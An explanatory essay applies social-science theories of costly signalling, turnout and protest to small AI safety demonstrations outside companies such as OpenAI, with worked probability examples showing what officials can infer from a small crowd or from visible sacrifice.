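# Numbers and commitment as signals in small AI safety protests

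## What does a protest of a few dozen people communicate?

AI safety protests are public demonstrations by people who believe companies are developing artificial intelligence faster than anyone can control it. Protesters usually gather outside the offices of leading developers and ask for a pause, a freeze or binding law. Most protests draw a few dozen people, though large ones draw hundreds and some consist of one person on hunger strike. Few hinder a company's work for long, so any effect they have must come mainly through the officials, journalists, bystanders and company staff who see or hear of them.

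On Tuesday 20 October 2026, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in the Bayview district of San Francisco. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), they held signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and wanted AI development to pause while the public and Congress set limits on it. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched in August, organised the rally, which was part of a walkout across 50 US cities and campuses.

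A small protest tells different observers different things. The October protest of two dozen people came two weeks before the November election, when a member of Congress would mostly want to know how many votes stood behind the demand. Two dozen people are not a voting bloc, and the figure doesn't show how many others agreed but stayed at work. In Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, the reporter wondered before a protest of about three dozen people at OpenAI's headquarters in March 2026 what sort of person would turn up and what they would demand. At the October protest, the signs alone would have told a reporter that the grievances ranged from unaccountable companies to water. An OpenAI employee walking past probably knew more than the protesters about what the models can do, but could still learn that some strangers cared enough to give up part of a Tuesday.

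### Cheap and costly signals

A signal is an observable act from which others (the receivers) infer something they cannot see directly, such as how much a person cares. In *When Costs are Benefits*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2014) uses a narrower definition of communication, in which the person acting intends to convey the information. The wider definition is more useful for small protests because a poor turnout also informs people, though no organiser intends it to.

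An easy act reveals little, because nearly anyone might do it. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city favour a freeze on AI, and that 100 of them care intensely while the other 900 are mildly in favour. An online petition takes ten seconds, and 80 per cent of each group sign it. Of the 800 signers, 80 care intensely, which is the same one in ten that a receiver would have guessed before seeing any names. If the act is instead a night in jail, which ten of the intense group and one of the mild group accept, a receiver can be about 90 per cent sure that any one of those eleven people cares intensely. But the hardship also reduces the number of participants from 800 to eleven. Much of the argument about small protests is about how receivers weigh stronger evidence of commitment against smaller numbers.

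To put the same reasoning formally, suppose a person values the cause at *v*, gets a private benefit *b* from taking part, such as company or a following, and gives up *c* to do so. The person takes part only if *v* + *b* is at least *c*, so a receiver who sees them there can conclude that *v* is at least *c* − *b*. When *c* is close to zero, this tells the receiver nothing useful about *v*.

Biggs applies this logic to leaders, whom followers have good reason to suspect of seeking power or money. Martin Luther King went to jail in Albany, Georgia, in 1961 and announced that he would refuse bond, but he posted it two days later after hearing of concessions that the mayor then denied, which looked like desertion. When he was convicted some months later, King chose 45 days in jail over a $178 fine, and the mayor arranged for someone to pay the fine in secret. King was furious at being let out,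 and both men evidently understood that serving the sentence would have shown his commitment.

Ten-Herng Lai, a philosopher at the Australian National University, similarly argues that civil disobedience works mainly as a costly signal, with punishment as most of the cost. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024) use a formal model in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* and find that costs can help a policymaker learn from a protest because they make participation more credible, but that the presence of activists makes turnout less informative. By these standards, the October rally was a modest signal, because most participants gave up a few hours of a working day and an observer could suspect that many of them were regular protesters.

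### Tilly's four qualities

The best-known account of what protesters try to display comes from the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly. *Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances* (Tilly, 1993) traces the social movement as a form of politics to Britain between the 1760s and the 1820s, when campaigners against slavery, or for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, learned to combine mass meetings, marches and petition drives. The authorities routinely answered inconvenient demands from people without power by saying that the protesters were "a handful of malcontents", that most people in their position disagreed with them, and that some unscrupulous person was manipulating them. Campaigners used the new methods to counter these charges by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which Tilly later shortened to WUNC.

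Tilly's *Social Movements, 1768-2004* (2004) gives examples of how protesters show worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They show worthiness through sober behaviour and neat clothes, or by bringing along clergy and mothers with children. Matching badges, marching in ranks and singing together show unity. Headcounts, signatures on petitions and full streets show numbers. Protesters show commitment by persisting and accepting hardship, such as by turning out in bad weather, holding out against repression or making an ostentatious sacrifice. The visible participation of old and disabled people also shows commitment.

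The October rally was small even by local standards. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that in July 2026 hundreds of people met at OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The July march was probably more unified too. The writer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, joined it because it made one exact demand, that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing if all the other labs credibly did the same. Sloan would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The October organisers had a single slogan, but a passer-by who read about water on one sign and unelected companies on another might have thought the rally was against AI in general.

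Tilly used the four qualities in two ways. They belong to his definition of a social movement, which is a sustained challenge to people in power by means of repeated public displays of the four. They also form what he called a kind of scorecard, one that activists, opponents and onlookers came to share without ever sitting down to agree on it. He wrote it as a product:

numbers × commitment × unity × worthiness

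As any factor falls toward zero, the whole does too, and the movement loses its standing as a political force. But Tilly added that "One element could compensate for another", giving the example of a small movement that shows immense determination and unity.

Tilly never specified how much commitment makes up for a given shortfall in numbers. Taken literally, his formula implies that a protest with a tenth of the people would need ten times the commitment to score the same. But he proposed no unit for commitment, so the formula can't be used to determine whether 24 people on hunger strike outweigh 2,400 people on a sunny afternoon walk. In *(De)mobilizing Description?*, Wouters and Walgrave (2015) tried to make the scorecard measurable. They observe that Tilly developed it only in theory and did not suppose that onlookers actually do the calculation. They suggest that the lone man who stood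 in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 may have made up in commitment for what he lacked in numbers.

Their own data may help explain why such cases are unusual. Five coders rated 544 Belgian television news items about protests in Brussels between 2003 and 2010. The items usually stated the size of the crowd explicitly but seldom dwelt on the protesters' commitment. Wouters and Walgrave think journalists take commitment for granted in anyone who shows up. If they are right, journalists would notice the commitment of a few dozen protesters only if it was extreme.

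### Agreement, intensity and truth

A protest can carry at least three different messages, which people often confuse. It can signal that many others agree, that the participants care a great deal, and, in this case, that AI development is dangerous enough to stop. Whether that last claim is true doesn't depend on how many people turn up.

Turnout is only loose evidence of how many people agree with a protest. Protesters do not always reflect what most of the public thinks, as Della Porta and Diani (2006) point out in the textbook *Social movements*. This is true of large crowds as well as small ones. A small turnout also does not show that few people agree, because it leaves out those who agreed but had to work, never heard about the rally, disliked chanting in public or doubted that going would change anything.

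The sacrifices protesters make are evidence of how strongly they feel. Whether sacrifice can also be evidence that their claims are true is a harder question, but Biggs describes a case where it was. Before 1960, black Americans in the South could shop at stores that would not serve them lunch. Defenders of the rule cited a merchant's right to choose customers and white diners' right to eat apart. A distant observer had to weigh how much segregation hurt one side against how much ending it would hurt the other, and speeches could not settle that. When people accepted assault and jail for trying to buy a meal, they gave observers evidence of how badly the rule hurt them, which was the point in dispute.

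Someone who fasts outside an AI company is making a claim about what future machines will do, usually without any private knowledge of the subject. The fast can show that the belief is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. An employee who resigns from a laboratory over the same fear makes a stronger case because they gave up a job and saw the work from inside.

The October organisers made a similar argument. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable's page advertising the event, supports its claim that AI is dangerous with testimony from the industry. It quotes Evan Hubinger, a head of safety testing at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who wants to slow down and a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. The page offers crowd size as grounds for political hope, citing the million people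 who filled Central Park in June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze, which is an awkward precedent for a protest of two dozen people in Bayview.

### Sacrifice, disruption and witness

Visible sacrifice is commitment that protesters show by bearing a hardship themselves, such as fasting, arrest or lost income. Disruption is hardship they impose on others, for example by blocking an entrance. Biggs illustrates the difference with a labour strike. Strikers lose their wages, but they would gladly let a rich sympathiser replace the money, and this would improve their bargaining position. Their own loss is incidental because the pressure comes from the employer's lost profits. A hunger strike, by contrast, ends if the striker is fed, because the protest depends on the striker's sacrifice.

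Many protests burden both their targets and the protesters themselves. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group’s Criminal Trial* reports that in February 2025 members of Stop AI, a Bay Area group, chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and were detained by police. An observer could see people risking jail for a belief, or a nuisance and its lawful consequence. Biggs argues that the interpretation depends a good deal on whom the observer already identifies with and whether the cause seems legitimate. Sceptics have accused hunger strikers of eating in secret and have attributed self-immolation to derangement. Disruption also often inconveniences third parties who had no say in the decision and who may turn against the protesters.

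Della Porta and Diani's classic account divides protest by its underlying logic. Under the logic of numbers, a protest stands in for an election. Protesters use large marches and mass petitions to warn representatives that the majority in the country may differ from the majority in parliament. The logic of damage covers everything from strikes and boycotts to political violence, and it works by making it damaging to refuse the protesters' demands. Under the logic of bearing witness, activists run personal risks, often by breaking a law they think unjust, to show how strongly they are committed to an aim they consider vital for humanity's future. Della Porta and Diani write that such action does not aim to convince anyone that the protesters are "a majority or a threat".

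Two dozen people cannot show what a majority wants, but they can block a door or bear witness. Della Porta and Diani do not tie bearing witness to any size of group, which implies that a small turnout does not make it fail by its own standard.

The October rally does not fit neatly into any of these logics. It took the form of a demonstration of numbers but drew few people, KQED's account mentions no blockade, and it demanded little sacrifice. Protesters also cannot choose which logic their audience applies. An official who usually judges protests by their size may judge a hunger strike that way too.

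Receivers can read a small protest whose members have visibly given something up in two ways, both of which go back to Tilly. The first is the compensation he described, in which hardship shows a strength of feeling that a large, comfortable crowd could not show, and receivers give the cause more weight because of it. The second is that the protesters are a handful of malcontents, and hardship strengthens that impression because people with ordinary opinions do not go on hunger strike in public. If the crowd stays at 24 but each person gives up more, receivers should move toward the cause under the compensation reading, and stay where they were or back away under the malcontent reading. Experiments that vary numbers and commitment separately can test this, though officials may not react in the same way as bystanders.

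## When does a low turnout count against a cause?

People who dismiss a small protest as a handful of malcontents are inferring from the low turnout that few people agree with the cause. This fringe inference is sometimes sound, depending on why others stayed away and how many people would have come if concern had been widespread. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have built formal models of both questions. In these models, the same small crowd can be strong evidence of low support in one setting and almost no evidence of it in another.

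### Why diehards count for little

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a leader who must decide whether to keep or change a policy. Each citizen has some private information about the policy, perhaps from their job or neighbourhood. Citizens decide whether to join a protest, which requires some sacrifice. The leader infers what they can from the size of the crowd, then decides.

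What a leader can learn from a citizen's attendance depends on how strongly that citizen already leans one way. Some extremists want the change whatever they privately know, and they protest in the hope that a bigger crowd will push the leader into it. Others stay at home whatever they know, because they stand to gain if the leader decides in ignorance. Many moderates, whom Lohmann calls rationally apathetic, are so close to indifferent that protesting isn't worth the trouble. The remaining citizens are activist moderates, who care enough to act but want the change only if their own information supports it. The leader can learn about the policy only from their choices to protest or stay at home.

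Suppose that 20 extremists in a town attend every protest against a local factory, and that 100 activist moderates will attend only if they think they have noticed fumes. If the factory is polluting, 70 of the moderates will notice fumes, and if it is clean, 20 will wrongly think they have. The mayor therefore sees about 90 people if the factory is polluting and about 40 if it is clean. The extremists attend in either case, so the mayor should subtract them from the turnout. In Lohmann's model, the leader does this and changes the policy if the estimated number of activist moderates exceeds a critical threshold. With a threshold of 50, the mayor would change the policy only if more than 70 people came.

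In Lohmann's model, the leader wants to know whether the policy is bad. An official who sees an AI protest is more likely to want to know how many voters share the protesters' worry, but the same reasoning applies. The official can't learn this from the attendance of people who would have come however few others agreed with them.

### What a small crowd should do to an official's beliefs

Imagine an official who gives even odds to two possibilities: that concern about AI is broad, and that it belongs to a fringe. A group holds a little-advertised picket outside an AI company. The official thinks that such a picket would draw under 50 people with probability 0.6 if concern were broad, since most worried people would never hear of it, and with probability 0.95 if concern were fringe. Fewer than 50 people come. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,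 gives the new probability of broad concern:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

So the small crowd lowers the official's estimate of the probability of broad concern only from 50 to 39 per cent. Suppose instead that the group had promoted a march heavily for two months, and that if concern were broad, such a march would have a 0.1 probability of drawing fewer than 50 people. With the other figures unchanged, a crowd of under 50 would lower the estimate to about 10 per cent, because broad concern would have been expected to produce a larger turnout.

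The official's estimate would rise if the crowd were larger:

| Event | Probability of broad concern if under 50 come | Probability if 50 or more come |
|---|---|---|
| Little-advertised picket | 39% | 89% |
| Heavily promoted march | 10% | 95% |

On these figures, a poor turnout hurts a quiet picket less than it hurts a promoted march, and a good turnout helps the picket almost as much. But the official would expect the picket to reach 50 people less than a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half the time for the march.

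The result also depends on the official's starting estimate. An official who began at 80 per cent because polls suggested broad concern would end at 72 per cent after the small picket, or 30 per cent after the failed march.

Holding several small pickets is riskier than holding one, but the fifth should change the official's mind much less than the first, because the same people tend to come and the same obstacles keep others away. If each picket were independent evidence, five would lower the official's estimate from 50 to about 9 per cent, roughly as much as one failed march would. Because they overlap, the drop should be smaller.

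These calculations treat everyone in the crowd alike. Suppose instead that 30 people come and the official recognises 25 of them from earlier protests. Those 25 would have come whether concern was broad or fringe, so only the five newcomers count as evidence. Whether five is good or bad for the cause again depends on what the official expected. If broad concern would bring roughly ten newcomers and fringe concern roughly two, five is ambiguous. Treating arrivals as random (a Poisson distribution) puts the probability of broad concern at 51 per cent, almost the same as the official's starting estimate. If broad concern should have brought 50 newcomers, five would count heavily against the cause.

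A crowd of mostly regulars gives the official very little evidence of any kind, so it does not by itself count against a cause.

Officials will rarely know the regulars this well. Ekmekci and Lauermann measure the informativeness of a protest as the difference in expected turnout between the two possible states of the world, divided by the standard deviation of the number of activists who come regardless. If broad concern would add eight people to a crowd and the number of regulars has a standard deviation of ten, informativeness is 0.8, and the eight extra people are hard to distinguish from normal variation in the number of regulars. If the standard deviation is two, informativeness is 4. A change of a dozen regulars is negligible in a march of 100,000 but can equal half the turnout at a typical AI safety protest.

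### Why people who agree may stay at home

Even a correct estimate of the newcomers may be a poor guide to how many people agree, because people decide whether to protest partly by guessing what others will do. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) gives an example in which ten people would benefit equally from a change of regime, which will happen if at least three of them revolt. Each knows how much they would lose by taking part, which could be anything from nothing to the full value of the change. A self-interested person should join if that loss, as a fraction of that value, is lower than the chance of being decisive, which is the chance that exactly two of the other nine join.

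Lohmann finds three stable patterns of behaviour among the ten people. In one, nobody takes part. In another, each person takes part with a probability of about 4 per cent, and the revolt has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. In the third, each takes part with a probability of about 28 per cent, and the revolt has a 57 per cent chance of success. The ten people want the change just as much in every case, and only their expectations of one another differ. An outsider who saw an empty square would therefore be wrong to conclude that nobody wanted the change.

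The sociologist Mark Granovetter had made a related point almost two decades earlier. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. It marks the point at which the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

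*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the crowd stops growing when *r* = *F*(*r*).

Granovetter's example is a square with 100 people in it. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the same person would break a window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one rioter.

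The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting "A crowd of radicals" in the first case and "A demented troublemaker" in the second. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's threshold model with people who sometimes join a little before they reach their threshold or fail to join afterwards. In one version, people departed from their thresholds only about 3 per cent of the time on average, yet most of the unpredictability disappeared because somebody would usually join early and make up for a missing person. The effect was much stronger in larger groups, which suggests that small pools of potential protesters remain closer to Granovetter's fragile case, in which one missing person can stop a protest.

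Macy and Evtushenko still agree that a crowd can get stuck at a size that doesn't reflect what people want. They describe a group in which everyone would join if one other person did, but nobody will go first. Its turnout is zero, even though its members are far keener to act than Granovetter's 100 people.

Predicting a large crowd can encourage some activists to attend a protest and discourage others. *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment conducted before two right-wing rallies in Germany. The researchers changed what potential participants believed about the likely turnout and then measured their intentions to protest. Left-wing activists were more inclined to go when they expected more people on their own side, as Granovetter's model would predict. Right-wing activists were less inclined to go,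 perhaps because they thought the others could manage without them.

### Leipzig and the informational cascade

Lohmann's main historical case is the 1989 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since the regime violently put down a revolt in 1953. On 4 September, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church with banners calling for an open country. From 25 September, Leipzig's citizens demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row, and more than 300,000 took part on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

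*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) analyses 42 of the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. Lohmann interprets them as an informational cascade, in which people act on what they infer from earlier participants' actions. East Germans who disliked the regime could not tell how many others felt the same. Each Monday's turnout gave them some evidence and so affected how many came the following week. In the model, protesting also becomes easier as more people do it, and the regime collapses once turnout has shown that more than a critical number of people would prefer an alternative.

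In this account, the effect of turnout depends on how far it departs from expectations. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) says that a small protest that is larger than expected can reveal very strong opposition and grow explosively, while a movement can collapse after a large protest falls modestly short of expectations. A turnout of 1,200 was impressive in a police state where people expected almost nobody to protest, but it would have been dismal in Leipzig that November.

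The demonstrations later dwindled, which Lohmann explains by arguing that they had less and less left to reveal. By then everyone knew what people thought of the regime. Crowds can therefore shrink because a movement has succeeded as well as because it has failed, although AI safety protests have clearly not reached that stage.

Lohmann also thought that opinion polls had little influence on the East German revolution, because most of the public did not know about them. Anyone can look up polls about AI, so people can learn less from a protest against AI about how many others are worried.

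The term "informational cascade" comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), where it describes a process that wastes information. People decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour. Each has a private hint about whether it is worthwhile and can see what earlier people did, but not their hints. If the first two people adopt it, the third should too, even after a negative hint, because the evidence from two adopters outweighs that hint. Since the third person adopts whatever their hint, later people learn nothing from that decision and are all in the same position as the third. If the first two people decline, everyone else declines by the same logic.

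These cascades are often wrong. If each hint is right 60 per cent of the time, the formula in the paper implies that a long line of people will settle on the wrong choice about 37 per cent of the time. A person relying only on their own hint would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so seeing others' choices hardly helps.

If protests work like this, when a thousand people stay at home because the first few did, their absence adds no evidence to that of the first few. An official who counted them as a thousand separate judgements against the cause would be badly mistaken.

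The two theories differ because they make different assumptions about what people want. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that nobody's payoff depends on what later people do, so nobody tries to influence them. Lohmann's protesters want a collective result, so they have a reason to influence what others believe. *Collective Action Cascades* (Lohmann, 2000) describes the disorder of mass protest as a by-product of a powerful way of pooling what many people know.

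People who attend AI safety protests probably want to change other people's minds, as Lohmann assumes. But someone who is worried about AI may stay home after hearing that only two dozen people came last time, withholding their own opinion because of what others did.

### When a crowd conveys nothing

In Lohmann's model, a leader can learn from a crowd because some citizens act on what they know. But *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) shows that a protest can't pool citizens' information if each citizen's information is too imprecise, however many informed citizens there are and even if their conflict with the policymaker is small. If the information is precise enough and the conflict small enough, a protest can pool all of it as the population grows.

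Because an official can't commit in advance to changing a policy at a given headcount, the way an election law sets the number of votes needed to win, the official will change it only if the crowd is persuasive. Suppose a citizen leans towards the change but has evidence that points slightly against it. Their attendance matters only if the crowd is on the verge of convincing the official. But a crowd that can almost convince a sceptical official ought to easily outweigh a sympathetic citizen's weak evidence. So the citizen protests anyway, and so does everyone else in the same position. The official realises that people are coming regardless of what they know, and ignores them.

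Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, tested this reasoning with 177 people in a laboratory and 721 online. A computer secretly picked one of two jars. The first held 60 gold and 40 silver balls, and the second held 40 gold and 60 silver. Each "citizen" saw the colour of one ball from the picked jar and could then send the message "Do not choose the Silver Jar". The "policymaker" saw how many messages arrived and then chose a jar.

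The payoffs biased the policymaker towards silver and the citizens towards gold. In the low-conflict game, the policymaker did best to choose gold if its probability was above 52 per cent, while citizens preferred gold if it was above about 45 per cent. In the high-conflict game, the thresholds were 77 per cent for the policymaker and 13 per cent for citizens. The theory predicts that protests can be informative in the low-conflict game, but that in the high-conflict game citizens will ignore the ball they saw and policymakers will ignore the citizens.

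The players did better than that. Citizens who had seen a silver ball sent the message 12 to 15 per cent of the time under low conflict and 35 to 40 per cent under high conflict. Those who had seen a gold ball sent it 75 to 92 per cent of the time across both games. So under low conflict, a citizen who had seen gold was five to eight times as likely to send the message as one who had seen silver, but only a little more than twice as likely under high conflict. Messages became more informative when citizens could see, before deciding whether to send one, which balls the others in their group had drawn.

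Many AI protests resemble the high-conflict game. Someone who thinks that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction is reason enough to halt AI development will protest on fairly weak evidence. An official who wants to be nearly sure of the danger before restricting a huge industry can see this, and so will learn little from that person's attendance. Someone who was unworried about AI until recently would be a more persuasive protester, for the same reason that the leader in Lohmann's model listens to moderates.

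A sceptical official can also cause the low turnout that seems to justify the scepticism. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, attending is a burden for many citizens, who weigh it against the chance of changing the decision. If the official needs a lot of evidence to change course, that chance is small, and citizens stop basing their attendance on what they know. Turnout can then stop conveying any information. Near that point, even a slightly greater burden can keep away everyone who had something to report, leaving only the people who attend regardless.

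### What officials would need to know

There is more theory than evidence on whether real crowds work as signals. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) extends the model to issues on which both sides can demonstrate. One side generally has stronger reasons to turn out, and a rational policymaker allows for this, so the more active side doesn't automatically win. Lohmann examined demonstrations for and against the Gulf War in San Francisco and Kansas City in early 1991 and found support for the signalling hypothesis.

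This evidence covers only two cities and one war, and AI is a different kind of issue. Supporters of rapid AI development have little need to demonstrate because development is going ahead anyway. An official therefore has no opposing crowd to compare with a small AI protest, and can't take the lack of one as a sign that people agree with the protesters.

Lohmann's theory also assumes that people judge their own influence sensibly. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp disputed this, arguing from 1990 surveys that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of success. Lohmann had already objected that people who have just helped to bring down a regime probably misremember how confident they were. If Opp is right, turnout partly measures optimism, so a movement whose supporters think the AI companies are unstoppable would draw smaller crowds than an equally popular movement whose supporters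 expect to win.

A rational official should also allow for obstacles to attending, such as bad weather. *Do political protests matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) used rainfall to study the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Rain keeps people at home without changing their opinions, so officials who allowed for it should have inferred the same level of public support from a small rally in the rain as from a larger one in dry weather. Yet good weather that day increased later support for the movement and the Republican vote in the 2010 midterm elections, and members of Congress responded to large protests in their districts by voting more conservatively.

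Madestam and colleagues conclude that the protests changed people's political views as well as revealing them, so politicians may have been responding to a real change in their districts rather than misreading the crowds. A poor turnout can therefore harm a cause even when people stay home for reasons unrelated to their support for it, because they miss the chance to persuade others.

For AI protests, officials often lack the information to make these corrections. They would need to know what people gave up or risked by attending. A student who protests outside OpenAI's office on a Tuesday afternoon might miss one lecture, while an OpenAI engineer might lose a career. Officials should expect fewer sympathisers to attend when they have more to lose. An official who doesn't know whom the organisers were trying to attract can't tell whether two dozen people is a low turnout.

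Officials would also need an expected turnout for comparison. For an annual march, last year's attendance is a reasonable guide, but AI safety protests are too new and too varied to have an obvious benchmark. The two dozen people at the October rally were a normal crowd for an AI safety protest, but compared with the hundreds who had marched in July, the turnout looked like a collapse. It looked even worse given the publicity for a national walkout, though one headcount in Bayview was a poor measure of a national event. An official could defend any of these comparisons, and each leads to a different conclusion. Many officials will have no expectation until a journalist reports how many people the organisers had hoped for.

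Suppose the official in the earlier example can't tell whether a crowd of under 50 attended a quiet picket or a heavily promoted march, and thinks both equally likely. The probability of such a small crowd under broad concern is then 0.35, the average of 0.6 and 0.1, and the official's estimate of broad concern falls from 50 to 27 per cent. If the event was a quiet picket, the estimate should have fallen only to 39 per cent, and if it was a promoted march, it should have fallen below 27 per cent. The organisers of a picket could correct the mistake by explaining how little they had advertised it. But the organisers of a failed march have an incentive to claim the same, so the official has reason to check how widely the event was advertised.

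## Can greater sacrifice by each person make up for few people?

Organisers who expect two dozen people can try to attract more or ask each person to sacrifice more. Tilly thought commitment could make up for low numbers but never said how much commitment would offset a given shortfall. An example with invented figures shows when this works and when it fails.

### A picket and a fast

Suppose that strongly concerned people value taking action on AI at 100 and mildly concerned people value it at 10. The burden of joining a picket, in lost time and awkwardness, is 5 for each person, and the burden of joining a fast is 50. Picketing is worthwhile for both groups, but fasting is worthwhile only for the strongly concerned, because its burden exceeds the value that mildly concerned people place on taking action.

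Imagine three towns in which everyone who would come out ahead takes part:

| Town | Strongly concerned | Mildly concerned | Turnout at a picket | Turnout at a fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

An official who sees only the fasts knows that every faster is strongly concerned, but can't tell town A from town B, which has ten times as many concerned residents. An official who sees only the pickets can't tell town A from town C, where ten times as many people are strongly concerned. An official who saw both could tell all three towns apart, since subtracting the number of fasters from the number of picketers gives the number of mildly concerned people.

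Greater sacrifice can make up for smaller numbers if the official is adding up how much residents care. By that measure, town B, with 2,000 picketers, totals 21,800 and town C, with 200 fasters, totals 20,000, so the two are nearly equal. If the official is counting votes instead, town B is ten times as important.

But an official can observe only what people gave up, which sets a minimum on how much they care. If 24 hunger strikers give up 50 each, the minimum for the group is 1,200, while for 2,400 people who give up 5 each on an afternoon walk, it is 12,000. To match the walkers' minimum, each hunger striker would have to give up 500, a hundred times what each walker gives up, as Tilly's product implies. Few acts are a hundred times as hard as a walk without being dangerous.

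### The same protest costs some people more

People can also make very different sacrifices to join the same demonstration. In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, the political scientist LaGina Gause (2020) bases a theory of how legislators respond to protest on this difference. Legislators who want to be re-elected need to know which issues are salient to their constituents, meaning important enough to affect how they vote. Legislators can learn this from protest, but how much they learn depends on who is protesting.

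According to the theory in Gause's chapter *Costly Protest and Political Representation* (2022), groups with few resources can protest only when an issue matters a lot to them, while groups with plenty can also protest about issues that matter less to them. On the scale from the earlier example, the burden of a march might be 50 for people who lose wages, pay for childcare and expect rough treatment by the police, and 5 for people with flexible jobs and savings. If the issue is worth 10 to both groups, only the second group marches.

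Real groups are less predictable, so suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a group cares a great deal about an issue. A poor group would march with probability 0.4 if it cared that much and 0.02 if it didn't. For a rich group, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a march should raise the legislator's estimate to about 90 per cent for the poor group but only 41 per cent for the rich one. If the group doesn't march, the estimate should fall to 21 per cent for the poor group and 15 per cent for the rich one. The fall is smaller for the poor group because poor people often stay at home even when they care a great deal.

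Gause tested the theory using roll-call votes from the 102nd to the 104th US Congresses (1991 to early 1997) and New York Times reports of protests about civil rights, civil liberties and minority issues. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than those of people who did not protest. They were also more likely to side with protesters who were from racial and ethnic minorities, had low incomes or belonged to grassroots groups than with better-resourced protesters.

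In *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest*, a university article about Gause's later book, Schmidt reports that legislators were 46 per cent more likely to support protesters' demands if the protesters were black rather than white, and 40 per cent more likely if they were Latino rather than white. They were also 32 per cent more likely to support low-income protesters than those with higher incomes. If these are relative increases, a legislator with a 30 per cent chance of backing a white group's demand would have about a 44 per cent chance of backing the same demand from a black group.

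Another possible explanation is that a legislator who votes with black protesters on civil rights may already share their views, or represent a district where many voters do. Gause's *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022) reports that a legislator's party, race and electoral vulnerability change how strongly they respond to low-resource protesters, but seldom change the direction of the response. The newspaper data are a bigger worry. If editors tended to ignore poor groups unless their protests were unusually large or dramatic, the sample would compare the most impressive protests by poor groups with ordinary ones by richer groups. Legislators' responses to the two would then differ even if they never thought about what anyone had sacrificed.

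Gause's comparison is also between protesters with fewer and more resources, rather than between small protests that demand sacrifice and large, easy ones. The findings fit the idea that legislators notice hardship, but they don't show how much hardship would make up for a smaller headcount. Related work suggests that politicians attend to both. Gillion, in *The Political Power of Protest*, studied civil rights protests from the 1960s to the 1990s and found a small but detectable effect on Congress. A protest was more salient to politicians if it involved over 100 people, but also if it lasted longer than a day or led to arrests, which a handful of people can manage.

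### Why a candidate might side with an intense minority

A passionate voter and a lukewarm one each have one vote, so it isn't obvious why a politician should care how strongly people feel. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the politician's sympathy. In the model, two candidates who care only about winning votes compete for three voters. The candidates know that two of the voters prefer one policy and the third prefers the opposite, but they don't know how intensely each voter cares. Each voter's intensity is either 1 or some number above 2.

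Before the candidates announce their policies, each voter can make a sacrifice of any size, such as volunteering or donating. The sacrifice has no direct effect on the election. Voters also care about things besides this policy, so a candidate who offers what a voter wants becomes more likely to get their vote but isn't certain to. The likelihood rises more for voters who care more intensely about the policy.

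In Hill's worked example, high intensity is 6, and each voter has a one in four chance of feeling that intensely. With Hill's figures for the other influences on the vote, a candidate who alone offers a mild voter's preferred policy raises the chance of winning that vote from 50 to 55 per cent. With an intense voter, the chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A candidate therefore does better by giving up 5 points with each of two mild voters to gain 30 with an intense one. In general, both candidates side with one voter against the other two when that voter's intensity is at least as great as theirs combined.

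The sacrifice has to be large enough that a mild voter wouldn't make it just to seem intense. In the version of the game where intense voters on both sides make sacrifices, the lone voter gets the policy only if both opponents are mild, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Before subtracting the sacrifice, an intense lone voter can expect to gain 6 × 0.56, or about 3.4, from making it, while a mild one can expect only 0.56. So Hill sets the sacrifice at 0.56, which leaves the intense voter about 2.8 better off and gives a mild voter no reason to pretend.

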